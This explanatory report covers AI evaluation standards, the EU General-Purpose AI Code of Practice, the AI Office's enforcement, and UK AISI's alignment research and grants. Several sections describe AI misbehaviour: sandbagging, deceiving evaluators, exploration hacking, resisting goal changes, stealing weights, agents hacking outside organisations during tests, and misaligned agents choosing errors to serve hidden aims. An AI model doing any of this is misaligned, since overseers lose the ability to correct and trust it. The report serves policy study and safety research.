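NIST can revise its guidance whenever it chooses. A formal standard is harder to change because dozens of national organisations have to agree on the text. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) quotes the definition of a standard shared by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which includes a note that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology, and experience". Research on testing advanced AI has produced few such results so far.

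### How the committees work

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI called SC 42, founded in 2017. More than 50 national bodies take part, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). ANSI, a private organisation that represents the United States in ISO, provides the committee's secretariat. The chair is a vice president at the technology company Futurewei.

Researchers join SC 42 through national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, which choose experts from companies, universities, government and consumer groups. These experts agree on a national position, and each participating country has one vote. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, so a large company can place staff on several countries' committees, while a small evaluation group may struggle to send anyone.

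A new standard starts as a proposal, which needs support from enough countries willing to supply experts. A working group writes a draft and answers comments on it, often over several rounds. The national bodies then vote on a full draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Consensus in ISO means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text after the committee has tried to reconcile the arguments, and it doesn't require unanimity. The process usually takes about three years.

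The European organisations CEN and CENELEC set up their own joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. It works in a similar way, but the final vote takes account of countries' populations. Once a European standard passes, every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. JTC 21 can also adopt an ISO/IEC text instead of writing its own.

Some European standards have legal force of a kind. The European Commission can request a "harmonised" standard to support a particular law, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The Commission then proposed delaying the high-risk rules and made the delay depend partly on whether the standards were ready (Christoph,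 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### Why evaluation research fits badly

If a committee had begun a standard on hacking tests in late 2024, the standard would appear in late 2027 at the usual pace. NIST can update its own guidance as models improve, but the committee would have to reopen a negotiated text repeatedly or publish advice that was already out of date.

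Standards often come after the technology they cover. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) cites a NIST plan that calls AI standardisation "a trailing edge function". The same plan found that few SC 42 projects were about measurement. One of those few, published in 2022, covers how to measure how well a system sorts things into categories. It suits a spam filter, which labels each message as spam or not, but offers little help in evaluating an agent that spends hours trying to break into a network.

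Tests that must stay secret are also hard to standardise. Anyone can buy a standard, and a developer could train its model on any test questions printed in it. A standard could therefore specify how to run and report a hacking test, but it would have to leave out the best tasks. Terms, record-keeping and basic statistics are easier to standardise because they change slowly and don't need to be secret.

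### NIST's early drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", detailed proposals that a standards committee can use as a starting point. NIST had heard complaints that AI standards took too long to write and that too few kinds of people helped to write them. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, since a larger committee has more disagreements to settle. NIST's solution is to collect views before the formal process starts.

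NIST asks for suggestions, chooses a topic and publishes a concept paper or outline. It then writes a draft, revises it after further comments and submits it to a standards organisation. People can give input by email or at a listening session without joining a national committee. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists NIST's AI consortium as a source of ideas. METR is a member, so independent evaluators have a way to contribute.

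NIST proposed four topics and took up two: public documentation of models and datasets, and AI testing. It released a full draft on documentation in July 2026. NIST had started the project to save time, but the testing draft was still an outline at the end of that month. Commenting on the outline in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) praised NIST's process on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

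The testing draft will give organisations a general way to plan their tests, with common concepts and room to set their own requirements. NIST says the draft won't focus on specific methods, so it is less likely to go out of date, but it also leaves out much of what the institutes have learned, such as how to get the best performance from an agent. A standards committee can still rewrite NIST's text or decline to take it up.

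### Measuring whether a standard achieves anything

Most standards organisations don't track what happens after they publish a standard. NIST commissioned Lane, an economist at New York University, to suggest how they could. The resulting report, GCR 26-069, is a proposal for discussion, and nobody has yet tried its method on an AI standard.

Lane recommends starting with a "theory of change", an account of how work on a standard should lead to the results its drafters want. For a testing standard, they might expect laboratories to adopt the same methods, buyers to compare products more easily, and companies to release fewer faulty systems. Evaluators would then know what to measure at each stage and, if the standard didn't work, could see which step had failed.

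They also need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose companies that adopt it had 10 serious failures per 100 products in the year before and 6 in the year after. The standard appears to have prevented 4. But if failures also fell from 12 to 9 at similar companies that didn't adopt it, 3 of those 4 would probably have disappeared anyway. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

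(6 − 10) − (9 − 12) = −1

So the standard prevented about one failure per 100 products. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard. Lane warns that companies that volunteer for standards work may differ from the rest. Careful companies might adopt a standard sooner and also fix their products sooner, which would make the standard look more effective than it is.

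The outcome can also be hard to measure. A good testing standard might lead companies to find more failures, so the number they report could rise while their products became safer. And if a law made the standard compulsory for every company, there might be no suitable comparison group, so evaluators would have to collect data before the rule took effect.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU began regulating the most advanced general-purpose models before a formal standard existed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires their developers to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberately attacking them, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use a code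 of practice to show that they comply.

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a process with nearly 1,000 stakeholders, as well as representatives of member states and outside observers. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter said their work took nine months, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission published the finished Code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Safety and Security chapter might indicate what the world will expect of advanced AI developers.

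Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

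### What the Code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to assess at least four risks before releasing a model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The signatory chooses its own measurable risk levels, but it has to justify them to the AI Office and explain why it considers a given level acceptable. It may not release the model if the risk is above that level.

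The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". The drafters' examples include benchmarks, uplift studies and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. Companies must also include open-ended testing, in case a model does something nobody thought to look for. Their reports to the AI Office must explain how they ran and scored each test, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs.

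Tying the duty to the state of the art helps avoid the delays of formal standards. If researchers find a better way to test for sabotage, signatories may have to adopt it without anyone rewriting the Code. The drawback is that a company may not know whether a new method already counts as the state of the art, and the AI Office will need enough expertise to argue the point.

Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities in ways that reduce the risk of underestimating them, for example by giving the model more computing power, providing tools or training it further. Their testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and test it with the kinds of tools it will have in real products. Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, including by sandbagging. No method reliably rules out such deception, so in practice they must use the best methods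 available. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for what their tests may have missed.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Signatories have to consider whether a model might resist changes to its goals, seek power or collude with other models, and whether it can tell when someone is evaluating it. Alignment evaluations cover much of this. The security chapter also treats a model as a possible insider threat that might sabotage the company or steal its own weights.

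Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators should get enough information, computing power and time, and the drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get access to the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards.

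After release, companies must give some outside evaluators free access for further study. They may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 working days. NIST's draft guidance on misuse had only suggested that companies consider waiving legal claims against testers.

How much this improves outside testing depends on how companies interpret words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often got limited access and little time, and criticised the Code for not specifying what appropriate access means. The Code does list several kinds of access, but a company can still argue that a particular test doesn't need them.

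### Where the Code's ideas came from

Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the work on the chapter. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Matthias Samwald had worked on evaluations, Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded UK AISI and Alexander Zacherl had been there early on. Markus Anderljung came from GovAI, a research group on AI policy. Some of the drafters therefore knew the institutes' methods at first hand.

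The Code's drafters explicitly name a RAND report on protecting model weights as an example of guidance companies can follow. They also allow for information on new risks from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office endorses it. The idea that companies should plan safeguards for successive levels of capability closely resembles the scheme METR had helped to develop, but the resemblance alone can't show who took the idea from whom.

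Elicitation shows how hard it can be to trace one idea from research to a formal standard or legal duty. Researchers had published ways to make language models more capable by letting them reason, use tools and respond to the results. In their 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American institutes credited such research as the source of their agent's design, so the step from research paper to government test is documented. METR asked NIST for more guidance on elicitation in September 2024, and NIST's next draft, in January 2025, included detailed advice on it.

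The next step, from the institutes to the Code, is an inference. Six months after NIST's draft, the EU's drafters adopted a very similar rule that testers should match the effort of a realistic attacker and allow for the possibility that they have fallen short. Two of the drafters had worked at UK AISI, which had made elicitation a regular part of its tests, but the Code's appendix on elicitation cites no source. Anthropic had also written a comparable requirement into its safety policy in October 2024, so the idea could have reached the drafters through a company or through several routes.

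The Code's influence on later work is easier to trace. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used the Code's wording to compare eight developers' testing practices, including those of developers that had not signed it. METR, an independent evaluator whose ideas may have influenced the Code, drew mainly on the Code's safety chapter for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for AI companies.

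### Who had too much influence?

One objection is that a small group of researchers wrote their own concerns into rules with legal weight. Loss of control is one of the Code's four named risks, although in 2025 it was still largely a prediction. The demand for outside evaluators also gives groups from the same field a larger role. When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

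However, the concern about control was in the Act before the drafters wrote the Code. The Act's recitals, which EU legislators approved in 2024, mention problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent" as well as weapons and hacking. The Commission and the AI Board, on which member states sit, also judged the finished Code adequate. The incidents of summer 2026 made the concern harder to dismiss, though the agents involved were being tested and people regained control of them.

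That reply explains the choice of risks better than the choice of methods. The Act doesn't mention model organisms or sandbagging. A different group of experts might have asked for less of this work and more on other risks, such as discrimination, which isn't on the Code's list of four risks. Researchers seem to have had a good deal of influence over how companies must test, within limits that legislators had already set.

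Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, made the opposite complaint in April 2025, arguing that the large AI companies had enjoyed privileged access to the drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that model providers were to have dedicated workshops. That draft also contained no key performance indicators, which would have given regulators set measures for checking whether companies met their commitments.

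The Commission could reply that the companies have to carry out the rules and know the most about their own models. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that build on the models. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead of keeping the indicators. Fixed indicators might have gone out of date quickly, and nothing in the draft shows that companies asked for their removal.

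The stronger evidence that the Code suits industry is that its final version lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could follow the Code's testing rules closely and still set itself a high limit. Leaving this to companies may simply reflect the state of the science, since no researcher can yet say what score on a hacking test makes a model too dangerous to release.

### What the AI Office can enforce

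Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to act against companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Christoph describes three increasingly severe powers. The Office can first demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including its source code. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

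The European Commission says the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these fall short. Before ordering a company to act, the Office can also open a formal "structured dialogue". If the company then offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Companies that haven't signed the Code can expect more requests for information than those that have.

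Much of this requires expertise that the Office can't supply alone. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. The Office has also made Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, its lead scientific adviser, and it pays METR for help with loss-of-control risks.

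The unit that oversees the most advanced models is small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. He adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess such models. The Office may therefore have to hire from the same groups that companies need for their own outside evaluations.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question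 was whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer such requests after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Office was assessing their replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

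Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing on a model before its release. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but it's unclear whether that includes a test that reached real companies by mistake. The Code's drafters expected companies to manage risks throughout development, including before release. If the lawyers are right, the Office may be unable to enforce that expectation for models that were unreleased at the time of the attacks.

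## How governments fund and steer alignment research

Regulators and government testers can only use methods that already exist, and the methods for checking alignment are still weak. The British government has started paying for better ones through UK AISI, which does some of the research itself, publishes lists of unsolved problems and gives grants to people to work on them. The American centre relies more on agreements under which partners share models, staff time and tools.

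### The British research agenda

In its May 2025 agenda, the UK AI Security Institute said it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. It planned to promote outside research through grants and "problem books", which describe specific questions for other researchers to take up.

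Two of UK AISI's teams work on models that might act against people's wishes. The control team assumes that a model may be misaligned and looks for ways to stop it from doing damage, such as having a second model monitor it. The alignment team looks for ways to train a model that wouldn't try to do damage. The institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that it needs both because, beyond a certain level of capability, human auditors could no longer keep up with a model's work and control methods would become unreliable.

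The institute had said it expected to investigate whether models would sabotage research, and this part of its agenda soon led to the tests in the case study described earlier. The alignment team's other plans were more theoretical, and the institute wanted outside specialists to do much of the work.

### Arguing that a system is safe

The alignment team organises its work around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older industries. Operators of North Sea oil platforms, for instance, must explain what could go wrong and why their precautions are good enough.

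An AI developer could argue that its model can't cause serious harm, that precautions would stop the model if it tried, or that it wouldn't try even though it could. Low scores in capability evaluations can support the first argument, but it gets harder to make as models improve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the first detailed attempt at the third argument.

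A safety case sketch outlines an argument that nobody can fully make yet. It lists every claim the finished argument would need, including those that have no evidence. For example, UK AISI's control team sketched a case that an AI agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive data. The company would first ask a red team to make the model leak data. It would then have to show that the red team had brought out the model's full ability, that the precautions would work as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk was cautious. The argument would fail if the red team did a poor job, even if the other two claims were true.

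In a post published the day after the agenda, UK AISI argued that sketches help researchers coordinate. The most useful problem for one researcher to work on depends on what others are doing, and people tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test. A sketch shows them which missing piece is delaying the rest.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" from established industries while moving away from the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly written arguments to justify releasing a finished system. The criticism seems fair for a company that writes its case after training a model. It applies less to UK AISI, which uses safety case sketches to plan research on systems that don't exist yet.

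### Debate before a weaker judge

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI company whose research agent is slightly better than its human staff. The agent could produce false results that people might be unable to detect. To prevent this, the company would train it through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The judge knows less than the debaters but may still be able to settle a dispute about one small step. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, honesty should become the winning strategy.

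In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but researchers have not yet found the same benefit when the judge had nearly as much information as the debaters.

In the sketch, one copy of the agent answers the staff's questions but can't run code. Another does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and send back something like a research paper. The company would then reset the datacentre. To show that this was safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

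- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
- The share of errors stays small once the company puts the agent to work.
- The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm.

For the third claim, the company would keep training the agent while using it. The fourth claim then depends on how much harm the agent could do between rounds of training. If one bad decision does at most ρ of harm and the company retrains the agent every k decisions, the harm between rounds is at most ρ × k. For example, if a bad decision could waste up to £100 of computing time and the company retrained after every 50 decisions, the agent could waste at most £5,000 between rounds. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions would grow roughly in line with ρk√T, so the average loss per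 decision would fall over time.

This reasoning fails if a single decision could be catastrophic, because ρ would then be enormous. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their sketch to low-stakes work. They also assume that a misaligned agent would choose its errors to do the most harm. With a 1% error rate, an agent would make about ten errors in 1,000 actions, which might do little damage if they were random but could be steps in a plan if the agent chose them.

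### Turning gaps into research questions

Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone can yet make a strong safety case from their sketch. One gap concerns the second claim, that good play leads to correct answers. A dishonest debater can present an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could find in a reasonable time. In earlier versions of debate, an honest debater had to point to the mistake to win.

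UK AISI's researchers were working on a version in which one system, the prover, breaks its argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is right. As a simplified example of how this might help, suppose an argument needs 1,000 independent steps to be right, and the estimator gives each one a 99.9% chance. The chance that they are all right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the conclusion even if nobody has found a specific mistake.

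The same example shows another gap. If the estimator instead gives each step a 99.99% chance, the chance that they are all right rises to about 90%. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step reverses the conclusion. The new version of debate needs questions whose answers are stable, meaning such small changes don't affect them. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to show that most useful questions have stable answers. Their version gives no answer to an unstable question, so instability would make the system less useful but not less safe.

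The first claim also has a gap, because training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a model avoided a strong counterargument to keep it hidden from people, its scores would level off as if it had reached its best, and the developer might wrongly conclude that training was complete. Researchers call this exploration hacking. It resembles sandbagging, but the model holds back during training, which affects what it learns.

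Human judges can also make predictable mistakes, for example because of common biases. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long period of training, but a debater could learn to exploit predictable ones.

UK AISI turned these gaps into questions for particular kinds of specialist:

| Gap in the argument | Research question | Field that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Do they occur in real debates between AI systems, and can new rules make them a losing strategy? | Complexity theory, machine learning |
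| Unstable answers | Can a theorem show how to turn an unstable calculation into a stable one, as in some other areas? | Theoretical computer science |
| Exploration hacking | If researchers train a model to hold back on purpose, which methods reveal or prevent it? | Learning theory, machine learning |
| Predictable human errors | Can a debate avoid questions that judges get wrong, even if nobody knows which ones they are? | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
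| Errors the model chooses | Can developers make a model pick at random among good answers, so that it can't pick the one that serves a hidden aim? | Reinforcement learning |

A complexity theorist could work on the second question without knowing much about AI safety. UK AISI thought there were already enough problems for about ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment. Some solutions would be useful even if debate failed. One commenter on the team's post did not expect debate to work but was glad it had led to smaller, more broadly useful problems.

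However, a safety case works only if all of its claims are established. If researchers had an independent 80% chance of establishing each of the four, they would have only a 41% chance of establishing them all. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest combining debate with other evidence, such as tests of behaviour or studies of what happens inside a model.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund alignment research. It began with more than £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies, including Canada's AI safety institute, two British research funders, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and others joined them in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the new total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

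Applicants to the Alignment Project had to look for ways either to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when the systems try to, or to design systems that don't try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the questions by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that specialists could go straight to their own field. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute wanted applications from newcomers as well as from people who already knew the subject.

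More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors judged each one on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical value, and on the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 applicants, and the institute's staff helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals. Sixty applicants received grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute could also offer computing power and advice from its own researchers.

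The projects cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which should make the system's reasoning easier for people to inspect.

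The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. With colleagues, they are applying those ideas to AI systems, including to what a system should remember. Developers can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with an employee.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Developers can't usually predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein helped develop a procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it on a larger scale and find out whether developers could use it to steer training towards better-aligned models.

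UK AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so most projects have been running for less than a year. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the funders and the size of the grants but no research findings.

The programme's future is less certain than it first looked. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government described the £27 million as available for alignment research, and officials promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It now says the whole £27 million was awarded in the first round. Several people who ran the programme have also left to start a nonprofit.

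In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say how much of this would go to outside researchers.

### Earlier British grants

UK AISI had run two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project.

| Scheme | Announced | Size of grant | Who could apply | Subject |
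|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | £200,000 | Organisations in Britain, working in any field | Protecting society and infrastructure from AI-related risks |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and nonprofits worldwide | AI security, including hacking and misuse |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers worldwide, in any discipline | Preventing harm from misaligned systems |

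The systemic grants funded research on the systems around an AI model, such as a hospital or an electricity grid. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) aimed to build a community of researchers on the subject, and the institute promised to connect them with officials. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a Cambridge research centre, mentioned plans for larger awards in later rounds. UK AISI's *Grants* reported that the institute chose 20 projects.

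The Challenge Fund gave UK AISI closer control of the work. A researcher from the institute helped each shortlisted applicant write the full proposal. Successful applicants had to attend regular progress meetings, and the institute normally paid them monthly in arrears if they had reported on agreed milestones. This suits a project with a clear product, such as a new test, but would be awkward for a mathematician who can't predict when a proof will be finished.

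The 20 systemic grants, at £200,000 each, would have cost £4 million, about a seventh of the Alignment Project's total. The institute's grant spending therefore moved heavily towards the behaviour of AI systems themselves, though its partners provided much of the increase.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also contributed to the Alignment Project, runs a second British public programme in this area, called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. UK AISI's alignment team thinks a full proof may be out of reach for advanced AI, so it has the more modest aim of proving that training would produce an honest system given enough time, data and computing power. Researchers would then need other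 evidence that real training comes close enough to those conditions.

### American agreements

The American centre steers research mainly by sharing resources, through its agreements with AI developers and NIST's consortium. It also has an agreement to work on testing with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data that stays with its owner. Such software could one day let a government run secret test questions on a company's private model without either side revealing its material to the other.

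None of these arrangements is a grant scheme for alignment research. NIST set up the consortium through cooperative research and development agreements, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and outside partners. Under US law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't give its partners money. A university group that joins may gain contacts and influence over guidance but has to pay its researchers from other funds.

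Other parts of the US government can pay for such work. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, ran a grant programme on the safety of machine learning systems with support from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

The American centre can also influence researchers by publishing what it doesn't know how to measure, as in the list of open questions by Keller and colleagues described earlier. Publishing such a list costs little, and researchers anywhere can use it. But a complexity theorist is less likely to spend two years on a new subject because of a list than because of a grant.

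### Signs that research has changed

The number of applications to the Alignment Project shows that many researchers were willing to work on alignment if someone paid them, but not how many changed research direction. UK AISI's alignment team had named Scientist AI as an existing line of research in May 2025, so LawZero's project was not new. Silverstein had also already developed her training procedure, though the grant may have given it a new purpose. The economists' project looks more like established researchers applying their methods to a new subject.

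There is better evidence that the sketches changed their writers' thinking. After the debate sketch came out, a member of the alignment team wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the alignment problem. The team also suggested that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn, might help prevent exploration hacking.

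In 2026 several members of the team joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies learning theory to alignment, to found a new organisation called Resolution. Resolution gave their earlier work together as one of the main reasons for the merger. Researchers might use learning theory to decide when to intervene in a model's training, and methods such as debate to decide what to train it to do. A gap in a government sketch seems to have helped bring the two groups together, although some of them might have started working together anyway.

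Companies' practices have changed as well. Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had defences against a misaligned model when UK AISI started its research on control. Its researchers had to invent both the defences and the attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using AI monitors of this kind. Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future models that reach certain capability levels. UK AISI may have encouraged these changes, but the companies have their own safety researchers and good reasons to worry about their agents.

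Measuring the effect of a grant, like that of a standard, requires estimating what would have happened without it. The Challenge Fund asked applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur", but applicants have an incentive to claim this even if it is false. UK AISI could learn more by following up the 41 teams that reached the Alignment Project's shortlist but were not funded. If 20 of them did the research anyway, that would suggest that about half of the 60 funded projects, or 29, would also have gone ahead without a grant, and that the grants produced about 31 extra projects. This estimate could be too high or too low. For example, it would be too high if the funded teams, which were presumably stronger, could more easily have found money elsewhere.

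An extra alignment project also adds less to safety research overall if its researchers would otherwise have worked on another safety problem. Resolution's founders acknowledge a shortage of experienced researchers and say they may worsen it by trying to hire the same people as everyone else. A grant that draws in an economist or a physicist avoids some of this problem, which is a good argument for the Alignment Project's efforts to attract newcomers.

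### Company money and the security remit

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also fund it. These companies might prefer research that makes their products easier to sell over research suggesting that they should slow down. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also noted questions about digital sovereignty, or how far a country depends on technology that others control.

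OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect which projects are chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. UK AISI runs the selection, so a company is unlikely to be able to veto a proposal. But researchers who hope for computing credits or a job from a developer may avoid awkward questions without being asked.

The projects that UK AISI has described in detail seem to differ from the AI companies' own research. Irving argues that safety teams inside these companies use a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Resolution's founders similarly complain that most of the companies' approaches rely on experiments and neglect theory. By paying for economics, learning theory and an alternative design such as Scientist AI, the fund has probably widened the range of ideas. Irving and the other founders are not neutral, since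 their new organisation depends on the case for independent research. UK AISI also picked its examples to show variety, so they may not be typical of all 60 projects.

The fund's two challenges cover how to make advanced AI safe, but not whether companies should build it or how fast. The companies are no doubt comfortable with that. However, the British government also wants economic growth from AI and might have set the same limits without the companies' money.

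Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questioned whether spending on safety can keep pace with the industry's growth. The sums are small. Resolution alone hopes to raise $100–150 million initially, several times the whole fund.

The institute's focus on security could also narrow research. Ministers ruled out a focus on bias when they changed its name, and the Alignment Project later asked for work on threats to "our collective security". The institute doesn't publish all of its research aims because some of its work is sensitive, so outsiders can't fully check what it has left out.

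UK AISI says it concentrates on the most serious risks and on work that suits a government body. It also planned to study less obvious security problems, such as whether people rely too much on AI, how AI affects the labour market, and whether users form emotional bonds with chatbots that leave them open to manipulation. Alignment research has clearly not suffered from the security label, since the institute launched its largest grant programme after the name change, but researchers who study bias have more reason to complain.

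UK AISI's own interests may have influenced the grants more than the companies or the security label did. The institute admitted that its list of research questions was more detailed in some fields than in others, largely because its staff and their collaborators had worked in those fields. Applicants from less familiar disciplines might have had to come up with their own problems, whereas a learning theorist could choose a well-defined one from the list. UK AISI said that the level of detail did not reflect a field's importance, invited proposals on unlisted problems and promised to expand the thinner sections in later versions. There has been no second funding round, so applicants have not had a chance to respond to a fuller list.

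## How researchers move between government, independent groups and companies

Many of the people who test advanced AI for governments used to work for the companies that build it or for nonprofits that evaluate it, and some later go back. These nonprofits are small. METR lists 27 technical staff, and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, lists five full-time researchers. The past careers of UK AISI's staff affect what the institute funds, because its list of research questions was most detailed in the fields they already knew.

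### Ways into government

The simplest route is an ordinary job. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in hacking, biology and measurement to get in touch. It also mentioned places for guest researchers and joint work with nonprofits. One CAISI team, which studies how AI performs in real use, also takes on people through a research associateship run by the National Academies. But by 30 September 2026, NIST listed all six CAISI teams as not hiring.

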